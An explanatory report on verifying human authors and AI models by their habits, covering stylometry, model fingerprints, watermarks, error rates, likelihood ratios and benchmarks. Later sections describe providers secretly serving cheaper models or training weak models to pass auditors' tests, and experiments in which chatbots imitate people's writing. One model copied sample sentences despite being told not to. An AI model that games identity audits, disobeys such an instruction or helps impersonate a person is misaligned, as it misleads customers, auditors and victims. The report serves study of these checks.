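# Verifying people and AI models by stable behavioral signatures

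## Verifying a source by its habits: terms and error rates

Verifying a source by its habits means working out who or what produced some content from regularities in it, such as a writer's punctuation or the answers a program tends to give. For example, a verifier may want to know whether a particular person wrote an email, or whether a paid AI service is running the model it advertises.

The question of who wrote an email can be part of a murder inquiry. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a cruise and went on emailing her family and friends in her name for almost three years. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts this case and other such deceptions. With the AI service, the stakes are mostly financial. A customer asks for a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT)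 by name, sends it some text and gets text back. Nothing in that exchange proves that the named model wrote the reply (Bruckner, 2026, *One Token Is Enough*), and a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model keeps the difference in cost. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of resold services for this kind of substitution.

### Style, fingerprint and watermark

A signature is any regularity in output that helps identify its source. A person's signature is their style, which stylometry measures, for example by counting common words or short runs of characters. These counts can serve as evidence because people keep reusing the same linguistic patterns, in combinations that differ from person to person, as Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) explain in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*.

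A language model's signature depends on how it generates text. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probabilities are spread; at temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the same question can get different answers on different tries, but the underlying probabilities stay the same, so anyone can estimate them by asking many times and tallying the answers.

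Bruckner did this by asking each model 30 times to "Name a random number between 1 and 100". OpenAI's GPT-4o answered mainly 42, 37 and 57. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Meta's Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Nobody designed these preferences. Bruckner traces them to how each model's vocabulary splits up words, the text it learned from and later tuning. A fingerprint is a signature like this, which nobody planted and which an outsider can read from the model's answers.

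A watermark is a signal deliberately added to a model's output. As the model generates text, the provider's software makes certain tokens more likely according to a secret rule, and a checker who knows the rule can later test whether those tokens appear more often than chance would predict. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) likewise distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's intrinsic characteristics, from watermarks, which are deliberately embedded. Some developers train a model to give a telltale answer to a particular prompt. This falls between the two categories because it is deliberate but is in the model, not in the ordinary text it generates. We call it a planted fingerprint, though researchers more often call it a backdoor or an instructional fingerprint.

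### Habits and keys

A digital signature depends on a secret key rather than on the signer's habits. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software condenses the document into a short digest and combines the digest with the private key to compute a string of bits. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the string fits the document. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, only the holder of the private key can sign, and the security of the system depends on keeping that key secret. The check fails if even one comma in the document changes. Collecting a thousand signed documents does not help a forger sign another.

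Habits, by contrast, become easier to copy the more they are observed. Every email a person sends gives imitators another sample to study, as does every answer a model provides to a competitor. A watermark is closer to a digital signature because its rule is usually secret, but the evidence is still a surplus of certain tokens in text that anyone can study. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) address a similar problem with biometrics, which include typing speed and voice patterns as well as fingerprints. They allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds, partly because biometric characteristics are not secrets and comparing them yields a probability, while checking a key yields a yes or no. Writing style is not on NIST's list, but both reasons apply to it.

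Checking habits is still useful when people use keys, because a key proves only that the sender has it. Whoever takes a victim's unlocked phone can send signed messages from it, and a person can sign a letter that a chatbot wrote. For AI services, *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider digitally signs a record tying each request to the answer returned, so that tampering along the way can be detected. *AEX* states explicitly that the scheme does not prove which model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) produced the answer, and if the signing company is dishonest, the record proves only that this company signed it. A provider could serve a cheaper model and sign every reply, so the customer still has to look at how the model behaves.

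### From a score to a verdict

A tester can try to identify a source or verify it. Identification means choosing the most likely source from a list of candidates. Li and colleagues tried to identify the model behind a disguised service from a pool of 27, and their top choice was right 80.6% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Verification means checking one claimed source. Authorship verification means checking the claim that a named person wrote a disputed text, using samples of that person's writing.

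When candidates are ranked, one always comes out on top, even if the true source is missing from the list. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, describe how this made results look better than they should have in earlier research on matching spent cartridges to guns. Every cartridge in those studies had a match in the set, so an examiner only had to find the closest one, which would be improper in real casework. Li and colleagues' system can also answer that none of the candidates fits.

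Verification starts with a reference sample, material whose source is not in doubt. For an email, that means other texts by the supposed author. For a service, Bruckner's procedure uses answers from a deployment the tester trusts, such as the developer's own. The tester then puts the same short questions to the service under suspicion. For each question, a formula gives the distance between the two tallies of answers, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they share no answers. The score is the average distance across all the questions. The verifier accepts the claim if the score is below a threshold fixed in advance and rejects it otherwise. Programs that compare writing usually score similarity instead, and accept the claim if the score is above the threshold.

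Any threshold will produce some mistakes, because a source varies from one sample to the next and different sources sometimes resemble each other. False acceptance means crediting content to a source that did not produce it, and false rejection means failing to credit content to the source that did. Researchers measure how often each happens using pairs whose true status they know. The false acceptance rate is the share of non-matching pairs that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. Which error does more harm depends on the case. A false acceptance may mean blaming an innocent person for a threatening email, while a false rejection in an audit of AI services means accusing an honest provider of fraud.

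Research on verification often reports two summary figures. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair scores as a better match than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bruckner's test of model identity, on 165 genuine and 27,060 non-matching comparisons, gave an EER of 7.3% and an AUC of 0.971. For human authors, *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026), a large multilingual benchmark, reports an EER of 7.6% and an AUC of 0.968 for the best verifier tested.

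A system with a near-perfect AUC of 0.97 can still fall far short of NIST's standard for biometric systems. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false rejection rate below 5%. A false acceptance rate of 7.6% is 760 times NIST's limit. An operator could meet that limit by tightening the threshold, but the system would then reject more genuine texts, and the operator couldn't tell how many more from the EER or the AUC.

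### What an "accept" is worth

Error rates describe the verifier, but a court or a customer wants to know how likely the claim is to be true in a particular case, given that the verifier accepted it. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claimed source produced the content than if another source did. For a verdict, Guyll and colleagues give the ratio as the share of genuine pairs that receive the verdict divided by the share of non-matching pairs that receive it.

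At an EER of 7.6%, a verifier accepts 92.4% of genuine pairs and 7.6% of non-matching ones. The likelihood ratio of an "accept" is therefore 0.924/0.076, or about 12. To use it, take the odds that the claim was true before the test and multiply:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

Suppose the other evidence makes the claimed author as likely as not to have written the email. The verifier's acceptance then raises the odds from 1:1 to about 12:1, and the probability from 50% to about 92%. Now suppose any of 100 employees could have written the email, and nothing else singles out the claimed author. The same acceptance raises the odds from 1:99 to about 12:99, a probability of about 11%. The probability is lower because a false acceptance rate of 7.6% will produce, on average, between seven and eight false acceptances among 99 innocent colleagues, against at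 most one correct acceptance. Raising the probability from 1% to 90% would take a likelihood ratio of nearly 900, which means a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 1,000 with no loss of genuine acceptances.

Even with a very large likelihood ratio, a match can be unlikely to be the true source if there are many candidates. The forensic study *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example in which 100,000 guns are equally likely to have fired the shot before the comparison, and the likelihood ratio for a match is 10,000. The odds that the matching gun fired the shot are then only 1 to 10.

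The same calculation applies to rejections. If nine in ten AI services are honest, an auditor's test that wrongly rejects 7.3% of honest services and correctly rejects 92.7% of dishonest ones will reject about 66 honest and 93 dishonest services out of every 1,000 tested. Roughly two in five accusations would then be false. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but an auditor without an estimate of the real proportion cannot tell how many accusations are correct.

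People in court often confuse the strength of the evidence with the probability of the claim, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) instructs experts to state how much more probable their observations would be under one account than under the other, and to make clear that this does not settle which account is more likely to be true. The jury or judge decides that, based on all the evidence.

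A bare "accept" also discards information, since a score far above the threshold should count for more than one just above it. Forensic examiners therefore prefer to convert each score into its own likelihood ratio. The raw score can't serve as that ratio, and Barlow and colleagues explain why with the example of a weather forecaster. If it rains on only 60% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts may still rank the days correctly, but the 70% figure is unreliable. Calibration corrects this by running the verifier on many pairs of known status and fitting a formula that scales and shifts its scores until they behave as likelihood ratios. Those pairs should resemble the case, but for something like a threatening letter, comparable texts may be rare or unavailable. Barlow and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for how similar the pairs must be, so the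 expert has to decide, and the opposing expert can challenge that decision.

Researchers grade the resulting ratios with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises a verifier for each ratio that favours the wrong side, and more heavily the more extreme the ratio. Lower scores are better, and a verifier that always gives a ratio of 1, meaning that the evidence favours neither side, scores exactly 1.

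### Stable, distinct and costly to copy

To authenticate a source, a signature must be stable over time within that source, differ between sources, and be hard to copy. If it is easy to copy, a match could come from an imitator.

Bruckner tested stability by comparing two halves of the same model's answers, and distinctness by comparing the answers of two different models. The typical distance was 0.140 between halves and 0.463 between models. When two companies served the same model, the distance was 0.227, so the setting in which a model runs changes its fingerprint, but less than switching to a different model does. Bruckner did not follow the fingerprints over many months, and warns that they drift as developers update their models.

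Accuracy tests usually leave out deliberate imitation. Researchers build non-matching pairs from texts by different people or answers from different models, none of which were trying to pass for another. Biometrics specialists call such a source a zero-effort impostor. NIST's 1-in-10,000 limit applies to zero-effort impostors, and one of its reasons for restricting biometrics is that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". The EERs of 7.3% and 7.6% don't account for them either.

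Impersonation is producing content so that a verifier credits it to someone else; it is called forgery when the signature is a watermark. Obfuscation is changing content so that a verifier no longer credits it to its true source. Impersonation raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the verifier accepts texts that the claimed author didn't write. If the only realistic alternative to the claimed author is an imitator whose texts are accepted half the time, the ratio for an "accept" is 0.924/0.5, or less than 2. An "accept" then raises the probability of the claim from 50% to about 65%, instead of to 92%. If the imitator's texts are accepted as often as the real author's, the ratio is 1 and an "accept" provides no information, however high the published accuracy.

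The effort needed to imitate a source is harder to measure than an error rate, and it depends on what the imitator has to match. Bruckner argues that a provider whose cheap model could reproduce an expensive model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions would gain little from cheating, because it would be close to running the expensive model anyway. He doesn't claim a cryptographic guarantee. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that retrains a weak model specifically to pass the auditors' tests. Such a provider needs to match only what the auditors measure, which may cost much less than matching the whole model. It is similarly unclear how hard it is to imitate a person's style well enough to fool a verifier. Zeng and Nini found that there were still few systematic tests of established authorship verifiers against imitations written by language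 models.

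## How accurately software verifies the author of a text

The best authorship verifiers in one series of competitions reached an AUC of about 0.97 on long stories by amateur writers, where 0.5 is guessing. The best AUC was 0.60 on pairs that mixed essays, emails, memos and text messages. Systems that excelled on the stories did hardly better than chance on the mixed pairs, so the type of text matters more here than the quality of the software.

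### How the methods decide

The oldest methods count common words. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such counts on twelve of the Federalist Papers, political essays from 1787 and 1788. Historians could not firmly say whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written these twelve. A word like "upon" has little to do with an essay's subject, but Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly ever. Mosteller and Wallace calculated how much more probable each count was under one man's habits than under the other's, and the combined results across many words favored Madison for all twelve essays.

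Delta, a simple measure John Burrows introduced in 2002, compares the style of two texts. It takes the most frequent words in a collection, often a hundred or more, and expresses each word's frequency in a text as a number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' values for these words, so a smaller Delta means more similar styles. Without the rescaling, a few very common words such as "the" would dominate the result.

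Later programs often count short runs of characters, which also capture word endings, punctuation and spelling. *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022) describes a basic version used as a baseline in PAN, a long-running series of text-analysis competitions. The program lists the most frequent four-character runs in its training texts and counts each one in the two texts being compared. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts, which is 1 if the runs occur in identical proportions and 0 if the texts share none of them. The program accepts the pair as the work of one author if the similarity is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the similarity is below a lower one, and gives no answer in between.

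Two business emails will share many character sequences even if different people wrote them, so high similarity may be little evidence of a shared author. In 2014, Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published the impostors method, which accounts for this by using comparable texts by other people as decoys. The program picks a random subset of features and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the claimed author's writing than to any of the decoys. It repeats this many times with different subsets, and the score is the share of rounds in which the claimed author's writing is closest. If the texts are similar only because both are business emails, a decoy will be closest in many of the rounds.

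LambdaG, a method by Andrea Nini and colleagues, also uses other people's writing, but compares grammar. As Barlow and colleagues explain, software first hides the topic by replacing content words with their parts of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". From the claimed author's known texts it then builds a model of which word or symbol tends to follow which sequence. It builds 30 more models from random sentences by other writers, each using as many sentences as the first. For every word *t* in the disputed text, the program compares the word's probability under the author's model with its probability under each of the others, and adds up the logarithms:

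λ = Σₜ (1/30) Σᵢ log [ P(*t* | preceding words, author's model) / P(*t* | preceding words, model *i*) ]

If the claimed author follows "the N V" with "over" twice as often as other writers do, each such "over" adds about 0.3 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) to the total. A positive total means that the text's grammar fits the claimed author better than it fits writers in general.

Learned style embeddings use features that a neural network learns from data, rather than features chosen by people. A network such as LUAR converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train it on texts by known authors so that texts by the same person get similar vectors and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. The network can then process texts by writers who were not in the training data, and the verifier scores two texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. However, the vectors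 may reflect what people write about as well as how they write.

Large language models can also judge directly whether the same person wrote two texts. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 to do this, using pairs of texts with known answers. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, avoid such training. They have a language model rewrite both texts in a neutral style, then measure how well a model predicts the original wording of one text from its neutral version after seeing both versions of the other text as an example. If this example helps more than examples by other writers do, the two texts probably share a style.

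### The PAN competitions, 2020 to 2023

PAN's 2020 and 2021 tasks used English fan fiction, which is amateur writing set in existing fictional worlds. Each text was about 21,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words) long. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winning system had an AUC of 0.969, against 0.780 for a simple character-counting baseline. Entrants could train on up to 276,000 pairs of texts. Every author in the test had appeared in the training data, so a system could learn individual writers' habits before the test.

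The 2021 task removed that advantage by testing software on previously unseen authors and a new domain (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2021, *Overview of the cross-domain authorship verification task at PAN 2021*). Scores still stayed high. Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt (2021), in *Feature Vector Difference Based Authorship Verification for Open World Settings*, reached an AUC of 0.972 with hand-chosen features and a standard statistical classifier.

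In 2022 the organisers switched to essays, emails, business memos and text messages by native English speakers aged 18 to 22, and each pair combined two of these types. The best of seven submissions had an AUC of 0.598. When Stamatatos and colleagues ran three of the top 2021 systems unchanged on the new pairs, the AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.54. One of these systems judged only 10 of the 10,478 pairs to be by the same author, although half were. The organisers concluded that the earlier results might have given "the false impression that authorship verification is an almost solved problem".

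The four-character baseline came first in the 2022 ranking, which the organisers took as a sign that traditional methods might still beat neural networks on this task. The scoring offers a less flattering explanation. The ranking averaged five measures, one of which was F1, a combination of precision (the share of accepted pairs that are genuine) and recall (the share of genuine pairs that the verifier accepts):

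F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When half the pairs are genuine, a program that accepts every pair has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and therefore an F1 of 0.67. The baseline accepted 9,199 pairs, rejected 17 and skipped the rest, for an F1 of 0.669. Accepting pairs indiscriminately doesn't raise AUC, and the baseline's AUC was 0.546, lower than the best neural submission's.

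Mixing types of text was one of several changes in 2022. The text-message samples averaged only 601 characters, the training set had about 12,000 pairs, and the organisers had replaced names and places with placeholders. But length can't explain the whole drop, because the best AUC on essay–email pairs was still only 0.588, even though essays averaged about 10,000 characters and emails about 2,300. Current software can apparently detect little in common between a student's argumentative essay and that student's emails.

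The 2023 task paired written with spoken English. Kiefer and colleagues cite both years' tasks among the evidence that performance drops substantially when the two texts come from different genres.

### AuthBench: good at pairs, poor at searching

The AuthBench benchmark, by Huang and colleagues, is much broader. It contains 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages, including social media posts, news, literature and research papers. The best verifier was a general-purpose chat model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had an EER of 7.6% and an AUC of 0.968. Huang and colleagues compared the vectors that the model computes internally for each text, without training it on authorship.

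AuthBench also has a retrieval task, in which a system must find another text by the same author among 21,808 candidates. The best retrieval system ranked such a text in its top five for only 25.8% of the test texts, and the best verifier did so for 24.7%.

These results are compatible because each search involves so many comparisons. At the threshold that gives an EER of 7.6%, the verifier wrongly accepts 7.6% of non-matching candidates, or about 1,660 texts per search. For a genuine match to reach the top five, at most four wrong candidates can score higher, which is about 0.02% of the pool. The 25.8% success rate is far better than chance, since five random picks would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. But in most searches, an investigator with no suspect would still not find the genuine match in the top five.

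The verification task is also easier than it looks. Huang and colleagues count any two texts by different authors as a non-matching pair, whatever their language or genre. If the test set has the same mix of languages as the whole benchmark, about 87% of non-matching pairs are in two different languages, whereas one person's texts are presumably almost always in the same language. A program that ignored style and only checked whether the languages match would then have an AUC of about 0.93 (0.87 plus half of the remaining 0.13, for ties) and, with ties broken at random, an EER of about 12%. It would be useless for retrieval, because it would give every Korean candidate the same score when searching for the author of a Korean text.

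Genre probably helps in the same way. AuthBench's author labels include the dataset each text came from, so two texts by the same author always share a dataset, while most pairs by different authors do not.

The results for individual languages suggest that real models benefit from telling languages apart. The English embedding model gte-large had the lowest EER of all 50 systems on Hindi, 3.7%, but 26.3% on English. It was among the worst at Hindi retrieval, with a success rate of 13.9%. An English model is unlikely to be better at telling Hindi authors apart than English ones. It more likely separates Hindi from everything else, which is enough for a low error rate when Hindi makes up only 1.6% of the benchmark.

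A real case usually involves two people writing in the same language, often in the same genre. Huang and colleagues do not report an error rate for such pairs alone, so the 7.6% is best read as a lower bound on how often the same verifier would be wrong about them.

### AVShift: changes of genre, time and technology

AVShift, the German-language benchmark by Kiefer and colleagues, draws all of its more than 150,000 pairs of texts from one fan-fiction site, where the same people write stories, review other people's stories and chat in a forum. In the main genre tests, no author appears in both the training and the test data, and half the pairs consist of two texts by the same person.

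The fine-tuned Gemma model did best throughout. Within a single genre, its top F1 was 0.89 for reviews, 0.80 for stories and 0.78 for forum posts. Across genres, the highest was 0.77, for a review paired with a forum post, and pairs that included a story were harder. Accepting every pair would score 0.67, so 0.77 is a real but modest improvement. It is still much better than one would expect from the PAN results of 2022. One reason may be that reviews and forum posts on a hobby site are both informal comments to fellow fans, which makes them more alike than an essay and a text message. A model trained on a mixture of genres beat models trained specifically on the cross-genre pair being tested.

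The fine-tuned Gemma did better on an English test, reaching an F1 of about 0.87 on pairs of a news article and a tweet from the CrossNews benchmark. Kiefer and colleagues caution that the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to language.

Gemma's lead depended on having a lot of training data. When Kiefer and colleagues cut or extended every text to 500 words and shrank the training sets to equal size, a style embedding scored highest on reviews and stories, and a classifier with hand-chosen features scored highest on forum posts, though neither beat Gemma by a statistically significant margin. For an examiner with only a few thousand comparable pairs, a simpler method may be just as good, and it is easier to explain in court.

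The same experiments show why there is no standard list of reliable style markers. Kiefer and colleagues measured which of their hand-chosen features stayed constant when a person switched genres. Most were stable to some degree, but which ones were most stable depended heavily on the genres. When they compared the 100 most stable and 100 least stable features across different genre changes, the overlap was between 2% and 43%.

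Style also drifts with time. The F1 fell from 0.90 for two reviews written less than a year apart to 0.69 for reviews nine to ten years apart, and a large part of the decline came soon after the first year. For stories and forum posts, it started lower and fell by about 0.08 over the same span. A verifier with an F1 of 0.69 could still be right in nine out of ten acceptances while recognising only 56% of genuine pairs. Older reference samples would then mainly cause false rejections. Kiefer and colleagues conclude that, without further changes to the models, verification is reliable only for texts written fairly close together in time.

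Many people now write with the help of chatbots, which could make their styles converge. To test for this, Kiefer and colleagues divided the texts into four periods, the last from 2023 to 2025, and tested each period with a model trained on the other three. Accuracy did not fall consistently in the latest period, and forum posts from those years were easier to verify than those from any other period, with an F1 of 0.74. But nobody knows which texts had AI help, and fan-fiction writers tend to be hostile to it, so the result is weak evidence about office emails or student essays, where chatbot use may be far more common.

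### Topic in disguise

People return to the same subjects, so a verifier can score well by matching topics. This fails when someone else writes about the same subject, such as a colleague on the same project. Kestemont and colleagues checked the 2020 PAN results for this problem by measuring how similar the topics were in each pair of texts. Pairs by different authors that the systems wrongly accepted had more similar topics than those they correctly rejected. The systems also tended to miss matches when an author had changed the subject.

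*Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (2021) found that models trained on the same stories often relied on names, such as those of people and places. Replacing the names with placeholders improved the models' performance and helped them generalise to new material.

Verifiers can score much lower when a test controls for topic. Miralles-González and colleagues tested several methods on pairs of neighbouring paragraphs from Reddit, where the task was to decide whether the author had changed. LUAR's F1 was 0.78 on the 2024 version of the task without topic control and 0.60 on the hardest version with topic control. Their own method, using a model with 24 billion parameters, fell from 0.84 to 0.69. Directly asking a model of that size whether the author had changed did worse on both versions, with F1 scores of at most 0.62 and 0.54.

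Academic writing may be the clearest example of software matching texts by subject rather than by author. In AuthBench, research papers are the easiest genre for retrieval, with a success rate of up to 83.8%, compared with 11.9% for product reviews. LambdaG, which hides content words, does badly on academic papers. They gave the weakest evidence after standard calibration among the twelve collections that Barlow and colleagues compared. The two studies used different papers and measures, and some of the LambdaG pairs were written years apart, so the comparison is only suggestive. But researchers spend years on one subject and write in a formal style that leaves little room for personal habits, so a system that finds a researcher's other papers may well be relying on their subject.

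Hiding topic words reduces this risk but discards some genuine evidence. It's also unclear whether style and content can be fully separated. Miralles-González and colleagues cite earlier research in which features thought to be independent of topic varied with it.

### Length and strength of evidence

Longer texts are easier to verify. In AuthBench, one Llama model's retrieval success rate rises from 13.5% for texts of at most ten tokens to 54.3% for those over 500. The best EER falls from 10.4% to 4.8% over the same range. Ten tokens reveal little about style, so the 10.4% probably comes mostly from telling languages apart. The imaginary language checker would get about 12%.

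Barlow and colleagues varied the length of both the disputed text and the reference sample within a single language. They graded LambdaG by its log-likelihood-ratio cost, where 0 is perfect and 1 is worthless. For work emails with about 9,500 tokens in each, the cost was 0.05 or lower. For text messages with a reference sample of only about 100 tokens, it was above 0.9. Many threatening messages are short, and an examiner can't lengthen them, but a longer reference sample may help.

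Uncalibrated scores can badly overstate the evidence. LambdaG's total has the form of a log likelihood ratio, but it counts every word as new evidence, even when the author is only repeating a phrase. On one collection of news articles, a total reached 3,322, which taken literally means a likelihood ratio of 1 followed by 3,322 zeros. For a pair by different authors, the penalty is log₂(1 + LR), where LR is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10,000 that wrongly favours a single author therefore adds a penalty of more than 13. LambdaG's raw totals had an average penalty above 1 on every collection, which is worse than offering no evidence.

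Calibration on enough pairs of known status usually fixes this. With just 40 calibration pairs for emails and 60 for tweets, Barlow and colleagues still got some misleading results, with costs above 1. They propose two corrections that need no calibration pairs. One divides the total by the square root of the number of tokens in the disputed text. The other multiplies the total by the share of tokens that occur only once, so that repetitive texts count for less. The second correction did at least as well as ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests, and it was often the better choice for shorter texts. All the tests were in English.

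Thresholds can fail in the same way when the material changes. *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* reports that between the easiest and hardest of several divisions of the fan-fiction data, the AUC of O2D2, the top system of PAN 2021, fell from 0.987 to 0.895, while its F1 fell from 0.966 to 0.450. On the hardest division, O2D2 could still rank pairs fairly well, but its cut-off between "same author" and "different authors" was in the wrong place. An examiner who trusts a published threshold without checking it on texts like those in the case could make the same mistake.

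### Authors with no reason to deceive

None of these benchmarks tests deliberate imitation, because the fan-fiction writers wanted readers and the students were texting friends and family. A larger benchmark of the same kind would measure the error rates more precisely, but not how often an impersonator succeeds. Barlow and colleagues hope their correction for repetition will help against impersonators who overuse a victim's known habits, but they did not test it on imitations.

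## Experiments in imitating a person's writing

Imitators have fooled authorship software in 0% to 78% of attempts, depending on the experiment. Chatbots usually do poorly when asked to imitate an ordinary person's writing, and a stranger who isn't trying to imitate that person may do better. The most successful machine imitations came from a model that copied whole sentences and from an attack on a single verifier that judged texts of only about 250 words.

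### Volunteers copying a novelist

The early experiments used human imitators. For *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) recruited 45 people online, none of them professional writers or familiar with stylometry. Each volunteer supplied about 6,500 words of formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. For the other, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and then narrated their day in the third person, trying to imitate his style. The task took about an hour.

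The software had to identify the author of each passage from a list of 5 to 40 candidates. Its accuracy exceeded 95% at best on the volunteers' ordinary writing, but fell to roughly the level of guessing on the disguised passages. The imitations succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the method of analysis.

These results were evidence that software could not be trusted to identify people who deliberately change their style, but the experiment had no control group. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) repeated it with new volunteers and added a control group. This time everyone wrote about their neighbourhood, and about a third, chosen at random, were not told to change their style. With ten candidates, the software correctly identified the author for 37% of the control group's essays, 22% of the imitations and 14% of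 the disguised essays. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

Deception clearly helped writers avoid identification, but the honest writers were already hard to identify. Wang and colleagues explain that the 2012 baseline came from comparing each person's existing texts with one another. Those texts often shared a subject, which helped the software identify the writer. An essay on a new subject removed that advantage, even when the writer wasn't trying to deceive.

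The 67% is also hard to interpret because the assignment itself may have made the passages more like McCarthy's. A third-person story about somebody's day resembles a novel more than it resembles a school essay, whoever writes it. The replication doesn't settle this, because Wang and colleagues measured how often the software still found the true author, not how often it named McCarthy. They did find that imitation hid the author less well than simple disguise, the reverse of the 2012 result, and they suggest that the original third-person assignment may have made imitation easier.

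Wang and colleagues also tested automatic disguise by translating the honest essays into another language and back. Brennan and colleagues had found this fairly ineffective with earlier translation software. With a newer version of Google Translate, a round trip through Japanese cut the accuracy of authorship attribution from 37% to 24%, about as much as human imitation did.

### GPT-4o against six verifiers

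Zeng and Nini showed GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and asked it to imitate that person's style when rewriting someone else's text. The people it imitated came from three collections: emails by employees of the energy company Enron, text messages, and tweets from the UK.

The researchers tried four ways of prompting GPT-4o to imitate a person's writing. The first was a one-sentence request. In the second, the model wrote its own instructions, usually a checklist of the person's habits, and then followed them. In the third, the researchers told it to act as an expert mimic and supplied the checklist themselves. In the fourth, it drafted three plans, voted on the best, wrote five versions and voted again.

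Zeng and Nini then ran six verifiers on the results. Three were statistical methods, namely LambdaG, n-gram tracing (which looks for character sequences that the two texts share) and a version of the impostors method. The other three, LUAR, STAR and AdHominem, were neural networks. Zeng and Nini converted every score into a calibrated likelihood ratio.

The imitations mostly failed. The great majority of the average likelihood ratios favored an author other than the target, and none of the four prompting methods did consistently better than the others. The verifiers rejected imitated tweets most strongly and imitated emails least strongly. AdHominem was the weakest verifier. Its averages were close to neutral, so many individual imitations could have passed it.

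Some verifiers rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected ordinary texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for GPT-4o's imitations than for ordinary emails by other people, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. These are relative increases, and they imply that both verifiers did badly on the ordinary emails. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of those emails (1/1.69) and wrongly accepted at least 41%. N-gram tracing must have wrongly accepted at least 29%. LambdaG and the impostors method did slightly worse on imitations than on ordinary texts.

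Zeng and Nini attribute the higher rejection rates at least partly to the variety of GPT-4o's wording. They measured this in three ways, after cutting all texts to the same length:

- The size of the text after compression. Repetitive text compresses to a smaller file.
- Entropy, which is higher when words are harder to predict from how often each one occurs.
- The number of different words divided by the total number of words.

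The imitations scored higher than the target authors' own writing on all three measures in all three collections. GPT-4o varied its wording more than people do, so its texts contained too few of the repeated sequences that n-gram tracing relies on.

This explanation is less certain for LUAR and STAR, which are hard to interpret. Zeng and Nini suggest that these networks may be detecting machine-written text by accident. If so, they might also wrongly reject a genuine email that its author had asked a chatbot to polish. Zeng and Nini left GPT-4o's temperature at its default and did not test whether less varied output would have gotten past more verifiers.

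The experiment also uses a narrower range of source texts than its three collections suggest. To keep the content constant, Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text for every target in a collection. This makes the targets easier to compare, but all the email results start from one person's writing.

### Newer models, and one that copied

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models that were current in January 2026. They selected the 100 people whose reviews were most consistent in style from a pool of 2,144 people who had each written at least six Amazon reviews. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different type of product. Each model produced 400 reviews.

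An imitation counted as a success if the distance between LUAR's vectors for the imitation and for the three sample reviews was below 0.265. This threshold best separated pairs of genuine reviews by the same person, which were 0.197 apart on average, from pairs by different people, which were 0.371 apart on average.

| Model | Imitations below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
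| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Every model except Gemini had an average distance greater than 0.371. By this measure, their imitations were less like the target than a typical review by another customer. More detailed instructions made little difference for most models and made Grok's imitations considerably worse.

Gemini's advantage came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, and 690 did with the other prompt, which told it not to copy. People repeat themselves too, but Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches across all 100 people when they compared each person's first three reviews with their other three.

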